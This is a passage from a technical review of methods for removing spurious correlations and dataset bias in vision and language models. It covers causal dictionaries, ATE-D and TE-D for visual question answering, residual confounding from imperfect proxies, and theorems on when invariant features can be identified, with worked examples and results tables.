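The two sides can differ noticeably, so even a perfect dictionary would give only an approximate adjustment. For example, with two equally common entries that score 3 and −1, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.73.

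Chen and colleagues also tried other vectors in place of the cluster centres, including features from early epochs like those in CCD. This is a rare direct comparison of different proxies within one method:

| Dictionary entries | Exclusive | Co-occurring | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causal module | 22.1 | 67.0 | 56.8 |
| Random vectors | 22.1 | 66.3 | 56.1 |
| Early-epoch features | 27.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 |
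| Features of each label | 28.0 | 69.3 | 60.3 |
| Cluster centres | 29.7 | 69.6 | 60.6 |

Random vectors did not help, so the gain does not come just from the additional layers. But any meaningful vectors seem to provide most of it. Early-epoch features account for 3.3 of the 3.8 points that cluster centres add across all classes. The source of the clustered features made little difference. The exclusive score stayed between 29.4 and 29.7 with features from ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the much stronger BEiT-3. Reducing the dictionary from 80 entries to 20 lowered the score to 26.9.

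These results would fit if the entries were confounders, but also if they were just a varied sample of image content. Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot determine what concept each entry represents.

Dictionaries are still used in 2026, in modified form. *Prototype-based Causal Intervention for Multi-Label Image Classification*, by Li, Mao and colleagues, argues that a fixed dictionary can't adapt when the features change during training. Their model instead learns vectors that represent a set of co-occurrence patterns for each class, and uses them to build a separate bias vector for each image. The method was only competitive on MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, but it beat the previous best model by 5.44 points on the main measure of Sewer-ML, a dataset with stronger confounding.

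A different group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, applies a dictionary to software that infers personality from videos. Each visual entry is the average feature vector of people with the same race, gender and age. Since the dataset records these attributes, the entries have a known meaning. The method looks up the entries most relevant to an input x, combines them into a vector R(x), and adds it to the input's features:

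x′ = x + γ · R(x),

where the model learns γ. The weights of the entries therefore depend on the input, whereas the backdoor formula uses the overall frequencies P(c). Good labels do not repair this step, though the method may still work for other reasons.

### ATE-D: down-weighting what an autoencoder retains

Patil and colleagues distrust both early features and single-input branches, so they start with a fully trained biased model and discard most of the information in its features. They expect the simplest predictive features to survive, citing earlier evidence that networks with little capacity encode shortcuts first. Because the model's features come from the image and question together, those that survive could in principle include shortcuts that combine the two.

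ATE-D, one of two proposed methods, is named after the average treatment effect and treats the confounder as a distribution to average over. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each feature vector r into a short code and reconstructs r from it. The training loss is the distance between r and its reconstruction. ATE-D then clusters the codes into a dictionary D, which has ten entries for VQA-CP.

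In the second step, ATE-D reduces each feature vector according to how closely its code resembles the dictionary:

wᵢ = 1 − (1/|D|) Σ_j s(F_enc(rᵢ), gⱼ),  r′ᵢ = wᵢ · rᵢ.

F_enc is the compressing half of the autoencoder, gⱼ is a dictionary entry, and s is cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. A feature vector with an average similarity of 0.8 shrinks to 20% of its size, while one with an average of 0.1 shrinks to 90%.

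The method of Patil and colleagues differs greatly from the backdoor formula. They derive it by moving the average over confounders inside the prediction, as Chen and colleagues do, and then replacing the combination of feature and confounder with the similarity between them. The method also weights all dictionary entries equally, whether a cluster is common or rare, whereas the backdoor formula weights each by its probability, P(c).

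A more basic limitation is that the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the features accurately, so it keeps whatever accounts for most of their variation. If most photographs contain a large central object, the code will probably describe that object, and ATE-D will down-weight the object even when the question is about it.

### TE-D: subtracting a compressed copy

TE-D, named after the total effect, ties the confounder to each individual example. In the notation of Patil and colleagues, the total effect is

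TE = A_(m, C_m) − A_(m\*, C_m),

where m is the actual input, m\* stands for no input, and C_m is the confounder that accompanies m. Because the confounder is the same in both terms, its own contribution should cancel.

TE-D carries out the subtraction on features. It takes the biased model's feature vector z and compresses it into a confounder vector z_c, under two pressures. A classifier attached to z_c has to predict the answer, so z_c must remain useful. Meanwhile a penalty on the rate-distortion function pushes out everything else. For n vectors with d dimensions, collected in a matrix Z, the function is

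R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) · ZZᵀ).

The penalty, R, estimates how many bits per vector are needed to reconstruct the vectors to a precision of ε². For two-dimensional vectors with ε = 1 and a variance of 4 in each direction, R is ½(log₂ 9 + log₂ 9), or 3.17 bits. If the same total variance lies in a single direction, R is ½ log₂ 17, or 2.04 bits. The penalty is therefore lower when the vectors vary in few ways, while the classifier favours variation that predicts many answers.

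The debiased features are what remains:

z_te = z − z_c.

A further loss encourages z_te to resemble z more than z_c:

L_con = −log [ exp(s(z_te, z)) / (exp(s(z_te, z)) + exp(s(z_te, z_c))) ].

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, apparently by mistake, since minimising it as printed would do the opposite of what Patil and colleagues describe.) The full objective is

L_con + L_ce + L_ce^conf + α · R(z_c, ε),

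where L_ce is the main model's classification loss, L_ce^conf is the loss of the classifier on z_c, and α sets the strength of the compression. Gradients from the confounder branch do not flow back into the biased model, so learning z_c does not itself make that model more biased.

Subtraction removes exactly the confounder's contribution if the features are a sum, z = u(m) + v(c), and z_c equals v(c). If instead z_c = v(c) + e, the result is u(m) − e, so the whole error enters the main model's features. If e contains part of the object's contribution, the main model loses that evidence. If z_c captures only half of the bias, the other half remains in the difference, z_te, and the answer classifier trained on it can restore the bias's full effect by doubling a weight.

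### Accuracy on three tasks

Patil and colleagues used LXMERT as the biased model. They trained it from scratch because its usual pretraining data includes VQA v2, the source of VQA-CP's test questions. The scores below are therefore much lower than those others report for LXMERT. GenB, for instance, scores 52.8% here, whereas Cho and colleagues reported 71.16% with pretraining. Some of that difference is probably due to leaked test questions, and some to the ordinary benefit of pretraining.

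The last column shows accuracy on IVQA-CP, which has the same test questions but with the images edited to remove irrelevant objects. D-VQA_f is the feature-only version of D-VQA.

| Model | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | IVQA-CP, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.2% | 44.1% | 13.9% | 47.2% | 35.0% |
| LXMERT + ATE-D | 42.2% | 43.6% | 14.6% | 49.0% | 35.8% |
| LXMERT + TE-D | 43.4% | 48.3% | 14.4% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
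| D-VQA_f | 43.9% | 47.5% | 15.7% | 49.8% | 37.3% |
| D-VQA_f + TE-D | 44.6% | 47.8% | 15.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |
| GenB | 52.8% | 67.3% | 29.8% | 49.7% | 41.3% |

GenB is far ahead overall, but nearly all of its lead comes from yes/no and number questions, where a model can gain by reversing the training frequencies. On "other" questions, which Teney and colleagues consider more informative, TE-D is within a point of GenB, and D-VQA_f with TE-D is a point ahead of GenB. Patil and colleagues also stress that TE-D requires less compute. It adds 8.8 million operations to LXMERT, compared with 50.2 million for GenB, and needs only a few epochs of fine-tuning.

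The gains on GQA-OOD and NLVR2 are also small. In NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and the test data resemble the training data.

| Model | GQA | GQA-OOD, all | Rare answers | Common answers | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 59.8% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 57.7% | 74.5% |
| LXMERT + ATE-D | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.8% | 59.9% | 74.9% |
| LXMERT + TE-D | 59.9% | 56.8% | 51.4% | 60.1% | 75.0% |

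Accuracy on ordinary test data did not fall, which is encouraging. However, TE-D gained 2.4 points on common answers and only 1.6 on rare ones. If it mainly stopped the model from guessing common answers, one would expect a larger gain on rare ones. Patil and colleagues trained LXMERT for 20 epochs on VQA-CP and each debiasing method for another five, but report no control with five more epochs of ordinary training. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the additional training.

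All the results come from a single random seed. Patil and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the 0.7 points that TE-D adds to D-VQA_f, but they calculated this by resampling test examples, which accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. RUBi's accuracy on the same benchmark varied by about half a point from run to run.

### Did the features capture the confounder?

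Patil and colleagues infer from the 0.7-point gain that TE-D removes biases that depend on the image and question together, since D-VQA_f had already treated biases from either input alone. That could explain the gain, but TE-D may also have removed some question bias that D-VQA_f left. Patil and colleagues did not test on VQA-CounterExamples, which targets shortcuts that combine words and objects.

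Patil and colleagues also found that the classifier attached to z_c gives only 0.34% of the possible answers (roughly ten, if the list has the usual 3,000 or so), yet these are the correct answers to about 67% of the training questions. On the test set, the classifier's most frequent answers for each type of question match the training set's, although the test set's own most frequent answers are different. They conclude that z_c represents the dataset's biases.

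The features seem to encode which answers are common, but a question-only branch would also pass this test. "Yes" and "no" alone answer a large share of questions in such datasets, so a few answers can cover most of the training data without reflecting anything in the images. The test is therefore no evidence that z_c contains the cross-modal shortcuts that motivated the method, let alone a common cause of features and answers.

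The classifier on z_c also scored 28% on the VQA-CP test set, compared with 44% for the full model. Some of the classifier's correct answers may be lucky guesses. But relying on training frequencies lowers accuracy on this test set, so the 28% suggests that z_c may also contain some of the real signal.

The evidence for ATE-D is similar. A small network trained to predict answers from the codes reached 25% accuracy, and its predictions were concentrated on fewer answers than those made from the debiased features. When Patil and colleagues increased the weight of features that resembled the dictionary rather than reducing it, out-of-distribution accuracy fell significantly. This second experiment is more informative because it changes how the model uses the codes. It suggests that the codes contain something harmful but doesn't identify it.

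To measure reliance on a known shortcut, Patil and colleagues introduce a sufficiency score, λ. They divide the input x into a spurious part xˢ, such as the opening words "Is this person", and the rest. The score compares the model's certainty when it receives only the spurious part with its certainty when it receives everything:

λ = Σᵢ KL(f(y | xᵢˢ) ‖ U) / Σᵢ KL(f(y | xᵢ) ‖ U).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the distance between the predicted probabilities and the uniform distribution U. With two possible answers, a prediction of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.53 bits and one of 0.8 has 0.28 bits. If the model gives "yes" 0.9 after the full question and 0.8 after the opening words alone, λ is 0.52. If the opening words produce only 0.6, λ drops to 0.05. (The appendix describes λ as the share of certainty from the non-spurious part, but the formula there is the same and measures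 the spurious part.)

Both methods lowered λ for questions beginning "Are these" and "Is this person", and TE-D lowered it about as much as D-VQA_f did. This is direct evidence of less reliance on those phrases, but λ has limitations. It does not measure whether the answers are right, and it can fall even if the shortcut is unchanged. In the example above, λ would fall from 0.52 to 0.30 if the full question now produced 0.99 and the opening words still produced 0.8. The image also remains visible when the words are masked, so some of the certainty counted as spurious in λ may come from the image.

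The edited images in IVQA-CP test for a different shortcut, reliance on objects irrelevant to the question. A model that ignored these objects would score the same on the original and edited images. LXMERT lost 6.2 points after the edits and TE-D lost 6.7, so TE-D is no less sensitive to them, although it is more accurate than LXMERT on both sets.

Patil and colleagues argue for their method partly because they consider early-training features inaccurate, but they never compare those features with their compressed ones. They acknowledge that rebalancing or augmenting the data works better than methods like theirs, which change features.

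### How much bias an imperfect confounder leaves

A simple calculation shows why a proxy has to be very accurate before adjustment removes most of the bias. Let C be a fair coin. The feature M and the answer A each match C with probability 0.9, independently of each other, and M has no effect on A. They are still strongly associated:

P(A=1 | M=1) − P(A=1 | M=0) = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

Adjusting for C removes all of this. Suppose instead that only a proxy Ĉ is available, which matches C 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to M and A. Among examples with Ĉ = 1, the probability that C is also 1 depends on M:

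- if M = 1, it is 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97;
- if M = 0, it is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

The corresponding probabilities that A = 1 are 0.88 and 0.35. The difference of 0.53 is spurious, and it is the same among examples with Ĉ = 0. This residual confounding occurs because the proxy does not fully determine C, so M still provides information about C and, through C, about A.

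| How often the proxy matches C | Spurious difference after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 |

A proxy that is right four times in five removes only about a sixth of the bias. At 95%, two fifths of it remains.

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Sander Greenland (1980), in *The Effect of Misclassification in the Presence of Covariates*, showed that random errors in recording a confounder lead to only partial control of confounding. Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl (2014), in *Measurement Bias and Effect Restoration in Causal Inference*, showed that the exact effect is sometimes recoverable if the proxy's error rates are known. In the example with the 80% proxy, the combination A = 1, M = 1 occurs together with Ĉ = 1 in 32.5% of cases and with Ĉ = 0 in 8.5%. Correcting for the known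 error rate gives

(0.8 × 0.325 − 0.2 × 0.085) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.405,

which is exactly how often it occurs together with C = 1. Repeating this for every combination of A and M recovers the full distribution, and ordinary adjustment then works. Kuroki and Pearl also describe cases in which a second, independent proxy can take the place of known error rates. Debiasing methods rarely meet either condition, because nobody has recorded C to measure the errors against, and two proxies from the same network are likely to share their mistakes.

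### The dispute over substitute confounders

The table assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to M. This is doubtful for CCD, ATE-D and TE-D, which all calculate their proxies from the same features whose influence they are meant to correct. In the coin example, a proxy calculated from M alone would either be constant or reveal M exactly. A constant proxy changes nothing. If the proxy reveals M, all examples with the same proxy value have the same M, so there is nothing to compare. The problem is less extreme with real features because they have many dimensions, but holding the proxy fixed still holds the object fixed to the extent that the proxy encodes it.

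*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Yixin Wang and David Blei, 2019) proposes a closely related method, which statisticians have argued over, for problems with many causes at once. One example is estimating how each actor in a film's cast affects its revenue. A film's genre influences both who appears in it and how much it earns. The method fits a model with a hidden variable that explains which actors tend to appear together, then adjusts for that variable as a substitute confounder. Wang and Blei assume that no unobserved confounder affects only a single cause.

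In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) argue that a step in the proof is wrong because the causes can be independent of one another given the substitute even when the substitute does not contain the real confounder. For example, a variable can perfectly explain which actors appear together and still omit what links the cast to the revenue. Wang and Blei published a clarification of their theory the same year.

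This criticism applies more strongly to ATE-D. Its autoencoder is trained to reconstruct features without using the answers, so a good reconstruction is little evidence that the codes affect both the features and the answers. TE-D does use the answers, but a vector that predicts an answer could represent a hidden common cause, a habit of the question writers, or the object the question is about.

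## Why training data alone cannot identify the bias

Most of the biased models described so far learn from the same inputs and labels as the main model. Lin and colleagues proved that no amount of such data is enough to identify which feature is the bias. Identifying it also requires an assumption, usually that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the legitimate one.

### Two processes behind one dataset

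The argument applies to data pooled from several environments (sets of examples from different places, times or conditions), with no record of which environment each example came from. Lin and colleagues call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label, since its relation to the label then stays the same under any intervention on other variables. A spurious feature's relation to the label can differ between environments. The learning algorithm receives only inputs and labels, so it cannot distinguish two processes that generate the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. If those processes have different invariant features, the algorithm will misidentify the invariant features of at least one.

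Two binary features are enough to build such a pair. Call them shape and colour, and let the label be 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Which features match the label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

In one process, shape causes the label, which matches it with probability 0.75. The label then causes the colour, which matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The environments are equally large, so colour matches the label 85% of the time overall, and both features match it with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. In the other process, colour causes the label, which matches it with probability 0.85. The label then causes the shape, which matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 overall. The two processes therefore give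 the same overall probability for each of the four combinations of match and mismatch.

The difference matters once the data change. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If shape was the cause, a classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time and one that follows colour is right 10% of the time. If colour was the cause, the shape classifier is right 10% of the time and the colour classifier 85%. In both processes the spurious feature is an effect of the label, so the problem can arise without a confounder, that is, without a hidden common cause.

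Recording each example's environment would resolve the ambiguity. If shape is the cause, it matches the label equally often in both environments, while colour's match rate changes from 80% to 90%. If colour is the cause, its match rate stays the same and shape's changes from 80% to 70%.

### The scope of the theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example to any joint distribution of inputs and labels from several environments, as long as the spurious features carry some information about the label. There is always another choice of invariant and spurious features that, with suitable noise, generates the same distribution, and its invariant set includes something from the original spurious set.

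The proof swaps the roles. With one feature of each kind, it treats the old spurious feature X_s as the cause and draws the label from P(Y | X_s). It then draws the old invariant feature X_v from P(X_v | Y, X_s). By the chain rule of probability,

P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

which is the original distribution. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

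The theorem rules out a method that works on every dataset, but not one that works on most of the datasets people care about, because it assigns no probabilities to the two processes. For photographs of digits, the process in which shape determines the label is far more believable, but we believe this because we know what digits are. Restrictions on how causes produce their effects could also exclude the swapped process, but these would also be assumptions added to the data.

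*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves a related worst-case result for families of distributions that differ only in how the bias attribute depends on the label. For every learning algorithm, there is a family in which one fixed predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one member, is at most 50% accurate on some other member. The proof constructs two families that share a member. Any model that is more than 50% accurate on every member of one family is less than 50% accurate on some member of the other, and training data from the shared member do not show which family is the relevant one.

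### Inferring environments from a reference model

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It needs to know the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, that infers them from a biased model:

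1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Split the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with IRM or group DRO.

Invariance here means that

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h of the model's representation Φ(x). In other words, examples that look the same to the model have the same average label in both environments.

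Creager and colleagues proved that the ideal reference model uses only the spurious feature. With that model, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where the spurious feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the example above, if the reference model follows colour, colour always matches the label in one environment and never does in the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so an invariant learner drops colour and keeps shape. But if the reference model follows shape, the split makes shape unreliable, while colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, so the learner keeps colour.

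Creager and colleagues acknowledge that an ERM model that uses a mix of features is not guaranteed to produce the most informative split. Such a model can still be useful. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. EIIL worked better with reference models that had not finished training, which fits the evidence from JTT that models rely more on the background early in training.

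They tested the dependence on the reference model with coloured digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the training label 85% of the time on average, and they varied how often shape did by flipping some of the labels:

- With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the dataset's own environments.
- Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM.
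- Below 10%, shape was the better predictor, so ERM did well and EIIL failed.

EIIL did well at every noise level when a hand-coded colour classifier replaced the ERM reference model. Its failure with the ERM model therefore came from that model having learned the legitimate feature.

Simulations by Lin and colleagues show a similar pattern. Each dataset has one invariant and one spurious feature, and the spurious feature's reliability differs between two periods. The last three columns give accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

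| Spurious feature, average reliability | Invariant feature, reliability | ERM | EIIL | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.31% | 16.80% | 85.47% |
| 90% | 90% | 41.97% | 46.67% | 83.25% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.39% | 53.81% | 76.48% |
| 85% | 80% | 25.81% | 49.15% | 75.65% |
| 90% | 80% | 15.07% | 56.35% | 73.39% |
| 95% | 80% | 7.57% | 59.36% | 65.33% |

EIIL did worse than ERM only in the first row, where the invariant feature was more reliable than the other feature. A user who doesn't know which feature is invariant can't tell whether a dataset belongs in that row.

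### Swapping colour and shape

Lin and colleagues also built two sets of coloured digits that follow the two processes in their example. Shape determines the label in the original version and colour determines it in the swapped version. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Original test accuracy | Swapped test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
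| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM and LfF relied mainly on colour in both versions. EIIL relied mainly on shape in both, which is why it succeeded on the original digits and failed on the swapped ones. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, switched to the right feature.

LfF's 21.2% is surprisingly low given its large gains on Nam and colleagues' coloured digits. One plausible reason is that a quarter of the labels here contradict the shape, so many of the examples LfF upweights have labels that shape cannot explain.

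### When the easy feature is legitimate

Many real tasks, like the swapped digits, have an easy feature that is also the right one. To sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, a network should probably use colour, which it will learn within a few steps. A method that uses an early-stopped model as its biased model would therefore treat colour as the bias. JTT would upweight the tomatoes whose colour is misleading, which might be useful if they are unusual varieties and harmful if they are labelling mistakes. Dividing out the early model's predictions would be worse, because it would remove most of the evidence for ripeness.

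Early stopping, small models, small training sets and heavy compression all rely on the assumption that patterns that are easy to learn are spurious. Training a model on only part of the input relies on a related assumption, that anything predictable from that part alone is bias. The second assumption is often easier to defend, because someone who knows the task can judge whether, for example, a question without its image should determine the answer.

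Results for the assumption are mixed outside coloured digits. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.58% with ERM, 50.48% with EIIL and 44.38% with LfF, while IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.03%. They also trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them on Africa. EIIL raised accuracy from 58.31% to 64.79%, and LfF raised it to 61.69%. They conjecture that EIIL's reference model had learned the spurious features here.

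Benchmarks probably make the assumption look safer than it is. Researchers choose or build datasets such as Waterbirds because ordinary training fails on them, and it fails there because the spurious feature is easy to learn.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

So far each feature has been either spurious or legitimate, but a word such as "not" can be both. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such words from irrelevant features with two probabilities:

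- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" does not change whether the review is positive. Negation in NLI has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't reliably make it a contradiction.

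Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that this definition may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses others' broader argument that all simple correlations between input features and labels are spurious in language tasks, and contrasts it with the causal view, on which a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. On the causal view, the association between "not" and contradiction is partly legitimate, because it comes from the word's meaning as well as from the crowd workers' habit of negating premises. A biased model that learns the association cannot separate these two sources.

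Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap, another necessary feature, with an irrelevant feature, "!!", which they linked to the neutral label in MNLI. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on examples with high overlap and tested it on examples with low overlap. The labels were balanced, so overlap did not predict them, but accuracy still dropped sharply, especially on entailments. When they did the same with "!!", accuracy barely changed. Balancing a dataset therefore does not remove a model's sensitivity to a necessary feature.

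As overlap was removed from the model's internal features, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments fell substantially, while removing "!!" had little effect. PoE left overlap slightly easier to recover from those features than ordinary training did. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model must represent overlap to combine it with other evidence, just as it must represent "not" to understand "not good".

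This is another reason to expect subtracting a proxy to do more harm than reweighting by it. However, the experiments did not test TE-D or CCD, and the two probabilities are hard to estimate for new features because someone has to judge what the label would be after each change.

Necessary features also complicate testing. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of HANS non-entailments, but 93.6% of MNLI non-entailments whose premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. Part of the failure on HANS therefore seems to come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, rather than from reliance on overlap.

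### Auxiliary variables and their two conditions

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to use an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph, that is related to the hidden environments. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to environments based on Z. It chooses the split that makes the main model look least invariant, and trains the main model to minimise

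R + λ Σ_k [R_k(shared classifier) − R_k(classifier fitted to environment k)],

where R is the overall loss, R_k is the loss in inferred environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if an environment would do much better with its own classifier, as happens when the model uses a feature whose link to the label varies.

ZIN identifies the invariant features X_v if Z meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label:

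- For every split ρ(Z), H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once the invariant features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
- For every spurious feature X_s, some split makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. The feature's link to the label must therefore vary across that split.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary for ZIN, under similar assumptions. If the first fails, ZIN drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. The label itself cannot serve as Z, because splitting the examples by label would reveal the answer and make every feature look unstable. The same problem arises if ρ can assign each training example separately. EIIL does this, so the guarantee does not cover it, although it can still work when its fixed reference model is suitable.

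They checked the conditions in a simulation where the spurious link changed from south to north but not from west to east. Worst-environment accuracy was 77.21% when Z was the north–south coordinate and 16.84% when Z was the east–west coordinate. The east–west coordinate violates the second condition. Using the inputs as Z gave 25.99%, and using the inputs and labels together gave 58.85%. In the six simulations in the table above, where Z was time, ZIN came within 0.7 percentage points of IRM given the true environments.

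To predict smiling in CelebA, ZIN used other facial annotations as Z. Its worst-environment accuracy was 47.62% with one annotation, no better than ERM, but 67.27% with seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which could be partly an effect of smiling. If so, it violates the first condition, because Z must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. This condition is hard to verify because it refers to the invariant features, which the user is still trying to find, so the choice of Z depends on knowledge of how the data arose. The guarantee also covers only the selection of given features and linear mixtures of them, not the features that a deep network learns.

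A later method, TIVA, also uses auxiliary variables. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024), it takes them directly as inputs instead of passing them to a separate function that predicts environments.

### A few labels, or knowledge of the task

A small amount of labelled data from a changed environment can also settle the question. In 20 examples from a place where the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time, we would expect about 15 matches for shape and 2 for colour if shape is the cause. If colour is the cause, we would expect 2 for shape and 17 for colour. Twenty examples are enough to choose between two known candidates, but not to discover an unknown bias. The labelled validation sets that JTT and similar methods use for tuning can provide this kind of evidence.

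Puli and colleagues instead use knowledge of the legitimate signal. They damage that signal in the input and train the biased model on what remains. Shuffling small patches of a photograph destroys the shape of a bird but preserves much of the background, so any accuracy above chance should come from the background. For NLI, they shuffle short sequences of words or hide the premise.

The harm from an inaccurate proxy has an upper bound. Let ε be the root mean square difference between the proxy's probability for the label and the label's probability given the true bias attribute. Reweighting by the proxy then produces a training distribution that differs by at most m·ε from the ideal one, in which label and bias attribute are independent. The factor m grows when the proxy gives some examples' correct labels a very low probability, because those examples then receive very large weights. Measuring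 ε requires labels for the bias attribute, which limits the bound's practical use.

On a version of Waterbirds with the background correlation reversed at test time, the reweighting method reached 86.9% with shuffled patches and 87.2% with the true background labels, compared with 68.0% for ERM. Shuffled patches also raised JTT's worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset from 86.5% to 89.0%. For detecting enlarged hearts on X-rays from two sources, hiding the centre of the image gave 78.7%, compared with 81.7% when the source was known and 65.3% for ERM.

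The gains on HANS were smaller. PoE scored 66.7% with shuffled words and 64.5% with hidden premises, compared with 63.6% for ERM. Words are harder to separate into signal and bias than regions of an image, because "not" is still present after shuffling and part of its relation to the label is legitimate.

### How varied the environments must be

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) extends the impossibility argument to graphs (networks of connected nodes) in which only one part, the invariant part, determines the label. It shows that no algorithm can find this part without two assumptions about how the data vary. The proof again uses datasets with the same joint distribution but different invariant parts.

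Knowing the environments is not always enough either. In a two-feature simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), the first feature alone and the pair both appear invariant across two environments, until a third rules out the pair. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives general conditions for a unique answer: leaving out a true predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must make the relation to the label vary, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for missing true ones.

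Even then, an invariant set of variables may not be causal. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that any set containing all of the label's direct causes and none of its direct or indirect effects is invariant. The direct causes are therefore only the smallest invariant set, and identifying them requires two further conditions on the environments.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, quantify the variety required in a linear model where the environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features. If this effect is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If it varies, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

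k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, |E| the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the spurious features shift between them. Halving γ quadruples the data required. Their general guarantee also needs at least d − k + 1 environments, which is nine for ten dimensions of which two are invariant, though fewer can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

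Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the invariant features can be computationally infeasible even when the data are sufficient to identify them. They construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. If a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can do the same. In simulations inspired by this result, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

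Their evidence on photographs is weaker. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting, but the "high diversity" setting also removed the shared bias from the training data. ERM, which doesn't use environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

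## How accurately biased models pick out the bias

A biased model can mark the wrong examples even if the bias is the easier feature to learn. Some benchmark datasets include true bias labels, so researchers can hide these labels from a biased model and then compare them with the examples it picked as bias-conflicting. Precision is the share of picked examples that are bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting examples that the model picks. The F1 score, used earlier for HANS, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

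### Precision and recall of early-stopped models

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, compared several biased models on two training sets. One contains coloured digits, 98% of them bias-aligned. The other is a version of CelebA in which 99% of faces are bias-aligned, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias attribute. Each example is scored 1 − p, where p is the probability the biased model assigns to the correct label, and examples scoring above a cut-off are classed as bias-conflicting. Average precision summarises the ranking over all cut-offs. Random scores would give an average precision of about 2% on the digits and 1% on the faces.

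| Biased model | Average precision (digits / faces) | Recall (digits / faces) | Main model's accuracy (digits / faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
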